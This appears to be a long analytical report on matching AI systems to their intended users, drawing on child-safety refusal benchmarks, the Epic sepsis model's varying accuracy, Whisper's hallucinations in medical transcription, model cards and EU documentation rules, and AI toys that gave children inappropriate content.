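An integrator controls the system prompt, so one of the easiest corrections is to tell the model who its users are. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested four versions of such a prompt. The researchers wrote 299 questions that a child might ask about sex, drugs, self-harm and other risky subjects, and counted how often six models refused to answer or referred the child to someone better qualified.

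The first prompt described the model as a teaching assistant for children. The second described it as a maths tutor that should guide 12-year-olds without giving them the answer. The third added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant, and the fourth added a reminder to keep responses safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old.

| Model | Assistant for children | Maths tutor for 12-year-olds | Plus: nothing irrelevant | Plus: safe and appropriate |
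|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 56.2% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 65.9% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 71.6% |
| R1 Distilled | 6.4% | 17.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

The second prompt introduced both the child's age and the maths tutor role, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Khoo and colleagues credit the jump between the first two prompts to age, but a maths tutor has a reason to turn away a question about alcohol whoever asks it. For o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the largest gain came from the instruction to ignore irrelevant questions, which is unrelated to age.

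All six models refused less often with the safety reminder than without it, the opposite of what a buyer might expect. The reminder may have worked as permission to answer in a suitable way. It is unclear whether this made children less safe, because the benchmark counts refusals and doesn't assess the quality of answers.

Khoo and colleagues also examined questions that pupils had typed into real school chatbots. One pupil had written, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A prompt that limits the homework helper to school subjects might lead it to turn that pupil away. MinorBench would count this as a success, but KIDBench treats a refusal without guidance as a fault. An integrator that tests only for refusals could therefore choose a prompt that makes the helper turn away a distressed child without suggesting where to find help.

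MinorBench tested old models, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about current ones. Its results and KIDBench's still support stating the users' age in the system prompt and giving specific instructions for sensitive subjects. This would take the education company an afternoon, plus time for testing.

A description of the audience helps only if it fits the person typing. The helper's prompt gives an age range of 14 to 18, so the nine-year-old sister gets answers meant for a teenager. Neither benchmark tested what happens when the stated age is wrong.

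An integrator can also state in the system prompt that the users are patients, but can't include facts that only the user knows, such as that a headache came on within seconds. The integrator can instead instruct the model to ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test of this approach that compares models with and without a short instruction and records whether they ask key questions before giving advice.

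### Hospital software and a change of patients

In hospitals, a system's users can stay much the same while the patients it assesses change. The Epic Sepsis Model, a well-studied example, comes with Epic Systems' patient-record software and estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its users are doctors and nurses wherever it runs, but one hospital's patients can be much older or sicker than another's.

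Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a model as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, based on three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected other researchers' results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. One team tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the team's alert threshold, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The pooled AUROC across all the studies in the review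 was 0.65.

The change of patients may not explain the whole shortfall. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed it to differences in how accuracy was measured. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated it from the moment a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after treatment had begun. Singh said Epic was not wrong in its analysis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that the definition can matter a great deal for another sepsis model.

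Comparing hospitals within one study gives better evidence of how patients affect accuracy. Patel and colleagues report that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine networked hospitals. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had the highest rates of sepsis, about 12%, while the two with the highest AUROCs had rates of 4% and 4.8%. This is consistent with sepsis being harder to predict among sicker patients, but nine hospitals are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

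Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The first version of the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black, and many had low incomes. The researchers suggest that the model did poorly partly because the patients differed in these ways from those Epic used to build it. But they did not report accuracy by race, and they also used a different definition of sepsis from Epic's, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

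In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran in the background on the same encounters. The new version was better at every site. Because the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same for both versions, this is good evidence of a real improvement.

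But the model did less well in the two health systems made up only of specialist referral centres, which treat more complex cases. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site would have needed an alert threshold of 14 and another a threshold of 37, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another. Even at the chosen thresholds, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. All four health systems had adjusted the model before using it, and the study can't show how it would have performed without those changes.

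*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69. The paper's figures can also be used in the failure-rate formula, counting each false alert for a patient without sepsis as a failure.

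| Age | Share of hospitalisations without sepsis | Rate of false alerts | Share of all false alerts | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 25% | 0.8% | 2% | 35% |
| 34 to 69 | 52% | 8.9% | 37% | 59% |
| Over 69 | 23% | 32.2% | 61% | 67% |

The overall rate of false alerts is 12.4%. If the rates for each age group stayed the same, a hospital that treated only people over 69 would have a rate of 32.2% with the same software. A hospital with only young adults would have hardly any false alerts, but the model would miss about two-thirds of its sepsis cases. Each hospital would need a different threshold, and neither could tell this from the overall figure.

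The way predictions are scored can affect measured accuracy more than a change of patients does. The AUROC of 0.86 uses each patient's highest score. When Tuttle and colleagues instead assessed the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every correct one. A buyer comparing two hospitals' results has to check that both were calculated the same way before drawing conclusions about their patients.

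A better version doesn't reach every patient immediately. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

### Will newer models close the gaps?

A newer version of a model can narrow the differences between groups as well as raise the average. With the sepsis model, the gap between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 in the first version to 0.10 in the second. Some of that improvement may have come from adjusting the model at each site, which the buyer has to do.

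There is similar evidence for language models. In KIDBench, the stronger models made better use of hints that a child was asking, and their performance declined less over a long conversation. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the most capable reasoning models now rival or exceed doctors on demanding diagnostic tasks. Some of the measured failures may also come from the tests themselves. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues this about consumer health AI used for triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

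More knowledge doesn't necessarily help a model that lacks information about the user. Without a cue about the user, all 13 models in KIDBench scored within about 0.6 points of one another, although they differed greatly in size and ability. Most were small or inexpensive, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. But even a very capable model can't adapt an explanation to a nine-year-old if nothing suggests that the user is nine.

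Recent medical evaluations leave a similar question open. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written emergency cases. *CARE-Bench* (2026) covers 11 models and counts both missed care and unnecessary care, so a model can't score well by sending everyone to a doctor. Written cases like those in the urology study test what a model can do once someone has described the problem properly, and the 2024 models in the British trial already did well at that.

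Newer models could narrow the gap for ordinary users if they were better at noticing what a person had left out and asking for it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* casts doubt on this, arguing that training teaches models to continue from the information present rather than register what is absent. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users. They recommend testing with a diverse group of people before any release in healthcare. The same trial design would work with a current model.

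## How should a developer record whom a system is for?

Testing a system with real patients or pupils helps a buyer only if the developer records who took part and whom the system is for. The usual place for this is a model card, a document the developer publishes with a trained model.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages. Two of the three fields in its section on intended use are "primary intended uses" and "primary intended users". In the first, the developer states the tasks it had in mind, which may be as broad as labelling images or as narrow as recognising the plants of one region. In the second, it states whom it built the model for, such as hobbyists or businesses, which gives readers a clue to how well the model will handle unusual inputs.

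The third field, "out-of-scope uses", lists uses that a reader might mistakenly try. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

The rest of the card should list the groups and conditions that could affect performance, separately list the ones the developer tested, and break down the results by group. A reader can then compare the specified population with the tested one. If the card for the homework helper listed pupils aged 14 to 18 as its users and adult volunteers as its testers, a school could quickly spot the mismatch.

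Early model cards rarely allowed such a comparison. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, although those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Sections on uses mostly described what the model did, and only 8.1% of them mentioned ways of misapplying it. The intended audience was not among the main themes the researchers found.

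The survey predates ChatGPT, so it reflects early habits, but it still shows that documentation can be quick. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each. However, an outsider may not know whom a model's developer had in mind. Software that writes cards has the same limitation. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) has a field for the primary intended users and their expertise, but a language model can fill it with a plausible audience that the developer never chose.

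The leading developers now publish much longer documents, often called system cards. The one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 such documents from nine developers. The index's summary of that model covers advanced mathematics, unfamiliar games, and scientific and business tasks. A small education company can learn far more about a model from a system card than from a two-page card, but it still has to work out which results apply to 14-year-olds.

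### Whisper in the consulting room

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. Its model card names AI researchers as the primary intended users and adds that software developers may find the model useful. It also notes that transcripts may include words nobody spoke. OpenAI wrote, in a passage reproduced in Hugging Face's *Model Card*, "We recommend against use in high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". It urged users to test the models thoroughly in their own setting before deploying them.

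Two years later, hospitals were using Whisper through a tool built by the company Nabla, which transcribes and summarises conversations between doctors and patients. The Associated Press (AP) reported in October 2024 that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, in a story carried by the Pulitzer Center as *Researchers Say an AI-Powered Transcription Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). Nabla estimated that the tool had been used in 7 million visits.

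By then, researchers had measured how often Whisper invents text, a fault known as hallucination. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used recordings of 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments averaging ten seconds and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They looked for passages that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the speaker had said.

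Manual checks confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl. In 38% of the transcripts with invented text, the additions were harmful, such as violence that nobody had described, a made-up illness or a false claim of authority. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

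Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from the control group. When the researchers compared people of similar age, gender, race and education, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. The likely explanation is that speakers with aphasia had more silence in their recordings. Pauses and background noise made up 41% of their average segment, compared with 15% for the control group, and segments with more silence were more likely to produce invented text. After the researchers accounted for silence and the number of words, aphasia itself was only weakly associated with invented text.

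A developer's documentation should say that the system assumes people speak without long pauses. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that this assumption could also fail for very old people and people speaking a second language, whom a warning about aphasia would leave out.

A rate of 1.4% per segment can also mean a much higher rate per recording. A ten-minute consultation contains 60 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention in the consultation would be 57% (1 − 0.986⁶⁰). This may help explain why some developers told AP they had found hallucinations in at least half of their material. It is not an estimate for Nabla's tool, which the company had adapted to medical language.

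OpenAI told AP that it continually studies how to reduce hallucinations and uses feedback in its updates. Nabla said it was aware of the problem and was addressing it. The company required clinicians to edit and approve each note, though it said this could change. But its tool erased the original recording, for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript could check it only against memory.

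### What has changed since

When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. The researchers found no comparable hallucinations when they tested services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on the same segments. That comparison favours Whisper's rivals, however, because the researchers had picked segments on which Whisper had failed.

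Other developers have modified the model. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that its version produced no harmful hallucinations on the aphasia recordings Koenecke and colleagues had identified, but got stuck repeating itself on ten of them. Deleting any word or part of a word that lasted less than 50 milliseconds fixed the repetition.

The standard Whisper model still has trouble with silence and noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) as finding that a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version in their own test.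 They reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, which slightly reduced accuracy on real speech.

These percentages don't apply to consultations, which are mostly talk, but they show that the weakness remains after several years of research. As with any downloadable model, each fix helps only those who install it.

### Why the warning did not keep Whisper out of hospitals

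The wording of OpenAI's warning was part of the problem, because "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" does not mention medicine. A toolmaker could argue in good faith that writing up a consultation is not a decision, especially if a doctor approves the note.

Nabla knew that Whisper could hallucinate, whether or not it had learned this from the model card. Clinicians may not have known, because they were using Nabla's product and had no particular reason to look up OpenAI's documentation.

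Companies that got Whisper from another distributor could also find a weaker warning. Microsoft's model catalogue page *openai-whisper-large* recommends using the model "with caution in high-risk domains", while OpenAI advised against using it in them. Microsoft's *openai whisper large v3* has a summary written by ChatGPT and refers readers to the original card for the intended uses. NVIDIA describes its version as ready for commercial use, links to OpenAI's card and states that anyone who downloads a model assumes the risk of any harm.

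The best-supported explanation is that nobody had to follow the warning. OpenAI phrased it as a recommendation, and Hugging Face's *Whisper* lists the model under Apache 2.0, a licence with no conditions on users. A company could understand the warning, disagree and go ahead. Clearer wording might have led hospitals to ask Nabla harder questions, but only something binding, such as a contract term, could have obliged Nabla to stop.

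### What the EU's form covers

In Europe, developers have a standard form for this kind of information. Those that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commit to documenting their models, and the Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists what to record and who receives it. Developers must give integrators the information intended for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, receives the information intended for it only if it asks and explains why it needs it. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

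| Subject | What the developer records | Regulators receive it | Integrators receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | A link or copy, or a statement that there is none | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | The uses it intends, or those it restricts or prohibits, in about 200 words | Yes | Yes |
| Integration | The types of AI system that the model can, or should not, become part of | Yes | Yes |
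| Distribution in the EU | The methods by which the model reaches the market, and the level of access each gives | Yes | No |
| Distribution to integrators | The methods by which integrators can obtain the model | No | Yes |
| Training and test data | Their general scope, such as subject, geography and language | Yes | No |

The form's examples of distribution methods include existing software suites, APIs and apps for particular devices. A regulator could therefore learn about most of a model's authorised distribution channels, but not how many people each one reaches or who they are.

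The form has no field for intended users. This is consistent with the European Union's *Annex XII*, which lists what integrators must legally receive and begins with the model's tasks and the types of system it can go into. A developer can even complete the "intended uses" field by listing only the uses it forbids. The education company behind the homework helper might then learn that it mustn't build a surveillance tool, but not whether the model suits teenagers.

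The last row of the table shows a more serious gap. The education company needs a description of the test data to compare its pupils with the people and languages in the developer's tests, but the form provides that description only to regulators, not to companies choosing a model for a school.

### What companies tell the public

Companies publish some of this information themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their main models. Nine disclosed their top five distribution channels, and all 13 published rules about permitted and prohibited use.

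Companies disclosed much less about how their models were used and what impact they had. They scored an average of 25% on indicators about usage data and 29% on those about impact, which include the number of users and the largest business and government customers. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model, though the researchers credit Anthropic with releasing an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

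A company can score high on the index without having the information, because it generally gets the point if it admits that it lacks something and names the party that has it. IBM and Writer, the two top scorers, both sell mainly to businesses, and both said they lacked key information from deployers about how people use their models.

The index also has an indicator for who is permitted to use a model, but none for the people the developer designed it for or tested it with. These groups can differ widely, as they did for teenagers on ChatGPT.

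### Stricter practices for medical devices and drugs

Medical device manufacturers have to be more specific about their users if they follow IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering (designing a device so that people can use it safely). They begin with a "use specification", which describes the intended users, the patients and the setting. The user profile covers whatever could affect safe use, such as training, eyesight or hand strength. They then identify the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm and watch representative users attempt them.

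For a tool like Nabla's, such a specification would distinguish the doctor, who reads the note, from the patient, whose speech the model has to transcribe. It would also give the manufacturer a reason to recruit patients who speak slowly or pause often.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends testing a device with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Fifteen people are enough to find common problems, but about one in five such tests would miss a mistake that one user in ten makes. The method is useful mainly because it requires a separate test for each group.

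Companies that sell non-prescription drugs have to worry about customers outside the intended group, because people can buy these drugs without seeing a doctor. The FDA may want evidence that customers can judge whether a prescription drug is right for them before it lets a company sell the drug over the counter. In a self-selection study, researchers recruit people who might be interested in the drug, including some who should not take it. Each participant reads the label and says whether they could use the drug, and the researchers compare the answer with the participant's medical history.

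This is a harder test than asking whether people understand the label. Someone may understand it and still choose wrongly, for instance because they have forgotten the name of another medicine they take. In 2005 and 2007, the FDA's advisers voted against over-the-counter sales of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, partly because they doubted that customers could correctly judge whether the drug was right for them.

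The education company could use this method cheaply by showing the homework helper's product page to parents of children of various ages, asking whether the product suits their child, and counting how many parents of younger children say yes. A similar study might have shown what was wrong with the Whisper warning. OpenAI could have given the card to product managers at medical software companies and asked whether a note-taking tool for doctors was within its scope. If most had said yes, OpenAI would have known to rewrite the warning. Better wording would not have helped if most had said no but planned to build the tool anyway.

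Neither practice transfers completely to AI. A drug has a limited list of people who should avoid it, and a device has a limited set of tasks, but people can ask a chatbot almost anything. Labels also inform only the people who read them. A nine-year-old who borrows her brother's tablet never visits the product page, so the company needs a way to notice when its assumptions about its users are wrong.

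### A record for the homework helper

A developer can make the record more useful by writing each assumption about users as a claim that could turn out to be false. The example below, with invented details, covers the assumption about age.

| Entry | What the education company writes |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Everyone who uses the helper is aged 14 to 18. |
| Supporting evidence | The district issues tablets only to pupils of this age. Forty of them tested the helper in class. We have no evidence about who uses the tablets at home. |
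| Sign that it has failed | A parent or teacher reports a younger user, or more than 1% of a week's conversations outside school hours are about primary-school topics. |
| Response | Within five school days, ask the district to give each pupil a separate login, and add an instruction to explain more simply when a question suggests a younger child. Test the new version with children aged nine to 13 before releasing it. |
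| Person responsible | The company's head of product, by name. |

The most useful line is the admission that nobody knows who uses the tablets at home. If the model card gave only the age range, a school might assume that the company had checked who those users were.

The sign of failure has to be something a person can observe. "A user is under 14" would not work, because the company can't see how old anyone is. Questions about primary-school topics are an imperfect substitute, since a 15-year-old may need to revise fractions. Crossing the 1% threshold is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof that younger children are using the helper. Setting the figure in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

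The company should also decide how it will respond before anything goes wrong, when it has time to consider what it could realistically do in five days. One named person should be responsible, because the company, the district and the model's developer could each reasonably expect one of the others to act.

A record like this goes out of date when the product or its customers change, just as the trial of Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, went out of date when the chatbot was upgraded. The education company should review its records whenever it changes the model or the system prompt, or signs a new kind of customer. It should also share them with customers, so that the textbook publisher that licensed the helper for children aged nine to eleven would see that the first assumption was false for all of its readers.

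The helper's other five kinds of assumption need records too. Six records of this length would fill about two pages, no more than Mitchell and colleagues intended for a model card.

### Can a general-purpose developer list its users?

The education company has a definite audience, but the developer of the underlying model may object that it can't list its users because they could be anyone. The objection is right if the list has to name every occupation and age group. In Whisper's card, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not restrict a released model to its intended uses. It could hardly have predicted that a particular medical start-up would use Whisper two years later.

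A developer can write down whom it tested a model with, even if it doesn't know who will use it. It knows whether the tests included children, which languages they covered and whether any speakers had impaired speech. It can also describe the conditions under which the model tends to fail. A warning that Whisper may invent sentences during long pauses, with advice to keep the recording, would help both a hospital treating stroke patients and a doctor who stops talking to examine someone. OpenAI would not have to foresee either case to write it.

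The integrator knows its audience, so it can check how well the developer's tests cover that audience and run its own tests on whatever is missing. For this to work, the developer has to share a description of its test data with integrators as well as regulators.

To avoid blame, developers might declare everyone they haven't tested the system with to be outside the intended population. That would be unhelpful if they kept selling to those people. But a school that reads "not tested with anyone under 18" at least knows what to ask for before it buys, which it can't learn from a list of permitted users.

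## Do providers' terms keep a model from excluded users? The case of AI toys

OpenAI's warning about Whisper was only a recommendation. Developers (also called providers) can also write limits on users into their terms, which bind whoever opens an account. AI toys are an unusually well-documented test of such limits. They are dolls, robots and stuffed animals that send a child's speech over the internet to a language model and play the answer aloud. Most developers of the leading models don't allow young children to use their own chatbots, yet toymakers sell products for children as young as three that run on those models.

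### What the terms require

The consumer group PIRG compared five developers in March 2026. The table draws on two accounts of its findings, Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* and da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. The entry for Google's own chatbot reflects its August announcement about schools. Other terms may also have changed since March.

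| Developer | Minimum age in its own chatbot | Products for minors built on its models | What it asked a new API customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13, with a parent's consent until 18 | Allowed, if the integrator keeps minors safe | Basic details, such as an email address and a credit card |
| Google | Depends on the account; pupils of any age can have Gemini in Classroom | Prohibited for under-18s | Basic details |
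| Anthropic | 18 | The app's age limit apparently does not apply | Intended use, and whether the product was for minors |
| Meta | 13 | The app's age limit apparently does not apply | Basic details |
| xAI | 13 | The app's age limit apparently does not apply | Basic details |

Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that OpenAI's policies require companies that integrate its models to protect minors from content such as graphic self-harm, sex and violence. OpenAI also offers tools that detect harmful content, but it doesn't seem to require them. The toymaker FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead.

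A duty to keep minors safe lets the integrator choose the method. This suits a company that knows its audience well, but the duty doesn't specify how many bad answers in a thousand would be too many, or how long a conversation a toymaker should test.

Google offers Gemini to schoolchildren but bars integrators from building products for under-18s. These positions are compatible if Google trusts its own safeguards more than those of companies it doesn't know. But the ban would also rule out an education company's homework helper built on Gemini, however carefully the company had tested it.

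### Why an age limit in the app may not bind the API

Someone who signs up for ChatGPT agrees to a minimum age, but a child who talks to a toy makes no agreement with OpenAI. The toymaker holds the account, under separate business terms, and its staff are adults. A minimum age for account holders therefore doesn't stop a four-year-old from using the model through a teddy bear. To exclude that child, the model's developer needs a term about the product's audience, like Google's.

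A mismatch between a toy's age label and a chatbot's minimum age isn't necessarily a breach of contract. For example, if the plush bunny that connected to ChatGPT used the API, the minimum age of 13 in the consumer terms may not have applied to it. If it asked a parent to log in with a personal ChatGPT account, the consumer terms would have applied, but the parent would have been the one who accepted them.

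An integrator can adapt a model to younger users, which is a reasonable argument for treating the app and the API differently. The minimum age of 13 is also partly about privacy, because US law places stricter duties on online services that collect data from younger children. But the first argument depends on integrators adapting the model, and R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, doubts that developers check whether they do. Cross told Landymore that companies with no child-safe chatbot of their own were leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties".

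A developer's terms may also stop applying when a model passes from one company to another, because a contract normally binds only those who accept it. A developer that wants its terms to bind companies further down the chain needs a flow-down clause, which requires a buyer to impose the same conditions on its own customers.

Suppose a firm builds voice modules on OpenAI's API and sells them to toymakers. OpenAI's rules bind the firm. A flow-down clause would require the firm to write those rules into its contracts with the toymakers. If it didn't, OpenAI could act against the firm but would generally have no contract to enforce against a toymaker.

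Even a well-drafted clause can be hard to enforce fairly. OpenAI might see a single account for all ten toymakers' products, so closing it would cut off nine careful companies along with the careless one. The clause would work better if it also required the module firm to keep a list of its customers and disconnect any one of them on request.

### November 2025: the Kumma bear

*Trouble in Toyland* (2025) was the U.S. PIRG Education Fund's first annual toy-safety survey to include AI chatbots. PIRG tested four toys, and the worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or, by some accounts, the smaller GPT-4o mini.

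Kumma said that matches were for grown-ups, then explained how to light one. It also gave advice on where to find knives and pills. After about ten minutes of conversation, it moved on to sexual topics, described bondage and role play between teachers and students, and asked which would be the most fun to explore.

Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit.

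The terms gave OpenAI clear grounds to act, but it acted after outsiders had published their results. The company says it monitors its service for violations, and this may have stopped other products that the public never heard about. But the Kumma bear was already on sale when a consumer group held the conversations that led to the suspension.

### December 2025: a toymaker that OpenAI says is not a customer

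PIRG's next report, published on 11 December, covered the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up that Amazon sold for $84.99. Alilo advertised that the toy ran on GPT-4o mini. One conversation began with *Peppa Pig* and *The Lion King* and reached sexual topics after about 20 minutes, twice as long as it took with Kumma. The bunny then listed types of kink and objects to use, and introduced some of these subjects unprompted.

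*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from the company's domain. If so, OpenAI had no Alilo account to suspend and could not respond as it had with FoloToy.

The statement leaves several possibilities open. Alilo may have bought access through another company, as in the example of the voice modules, or used an account that wasn't linked to its own domain. It may also have named a model it didn't use. A flow-down clause would help if Alilo bought access through another company, provided that company had the clause in its contract and enforced it. It wouldn't help if Alilo named a model it didn't use, since a developer can't control a toy that doesn't run on its model.

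That month, Alilo told NBC News it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". PIRG tested the bunny again the following year and got much the same result.

### Which model did Kumma use after the suspension?

Less than two weeks after the suspension, Kumma was back on sale. The accounts of what it ran on conflict:

- Landymore reported in December that it was using OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models, and inferred that FoloToy's audit had satisfied OpenAI.
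- In March 2026, FoloToy still claimed to offer access to GPT-5.1.
- OpenAI told PIRG in March that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

If OpenAI never restored FoloToy's access, Landymore's inference about the audit was wrong. PIRG noted that FoloToy might not be telling the truth about its model. Landymore also suggested that FoloToy could have opened a new account under a different name or used a model whose weights OpenAI has published. GPT-5.1 was not one of those models, so in the second case FoloToy's description of its product would still have been false.

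Both companies may have been right. A toymaker without an OpenAI account might still get an OpenAI model through a cloud marketplace or a reseller, much as ByteDance did through Microsoft. No public evidence shows that FoloToy did this.

OpenAI did not clarify the matter, and the published accounts don't settle it. The remedy depends on what happened. A false claim about the model would be an advertising problem. A new account under another name would call for better identity checks, and a purchase through a reseller would call for a flow-down clause that lets OpenAI require the reseller to disconnect a banned company.

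### March 2026: signing up as a toymaker

PIRG then tested how hard it was to get access. It applied to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.". Four of the five asked "no substantive vetting questions", in PIRG's words. Most of the companies required only an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms. Only Anthropic asked how the applicant would use its models and whether the product was for minors.

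The researchers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms. Each took less than 15 minutes.

In the test, four of the five companies let an applicant with "toy" in its name get from sign-up to a working prototype without having to describe the product. The test doesn't show that a toy with thousands of users would go unnoticed later, because PIRG's simulated bears had no customers. It also doesn't show how well Anthropic's questions keep out unsuitable products. They can do so only if someone reads the answers and follows them up.

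PIRG also looked at toys already on the market. It found more than 20 that reportedly ran on OpenAI's models and at least five whose makers claimed they used Gemini, despite Google's ban. Da Costa names two of the toys said to use Gemini, the BubblePal device for stuffed animals and the Miko robot. Some toymakers may have named a well-known model to sell a toy that ran on a cheaper one. Google could at least have asked the companies that named Gemini, since their claims were public.

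OpenAI replied that its strict policies for protecting minors apply to every company using its API. It said it acts against companies that break the rules and runs classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to help detect harmful use. Google said developers may not use its AI in products for minors. Neither company explained in its reply why it doesn't ask about minors at sign-up.

Cross thought an AI company would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. With such a list, a developer could contact those customers when it found a fault that affected children, and could also check their products for violations first. Park (2026), PIRG's president, argued that AI companies should not be able to outsource child safety to third parties the public knows nothing about.

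### November 2026: what the filters caught

For its 2026 survey, PIRG tested seven chatbot toys. Two of them, the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The bunny suggested where to find bleach, batteries and plastic bags. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had changed after the previous year's test was not enough.

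Kumma did much better than in 2025. According to Daily Voice, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. FoloToy's audit may explain the improvement, but a newer model could too, and nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing what model the bear was using.

Both toys that failed became less reliable as the conversation continued. A test that starts a new conversation for every question would not detect this. It would also not reflect how children play, since a child may talk to a toy for an hour and return to it the next day.

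A filter can also do well in a short test and still fail regularly in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a toy's filter lets through one harmful answer in 1,000 and that each answer carries the same independent risk. A tester who collects 200 answers has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.999²⁰⁰). A child who gets 50 answers a day gets 1,500 in a month and has a 78% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the filter weakens over a long conversation, the child's risk is higher.

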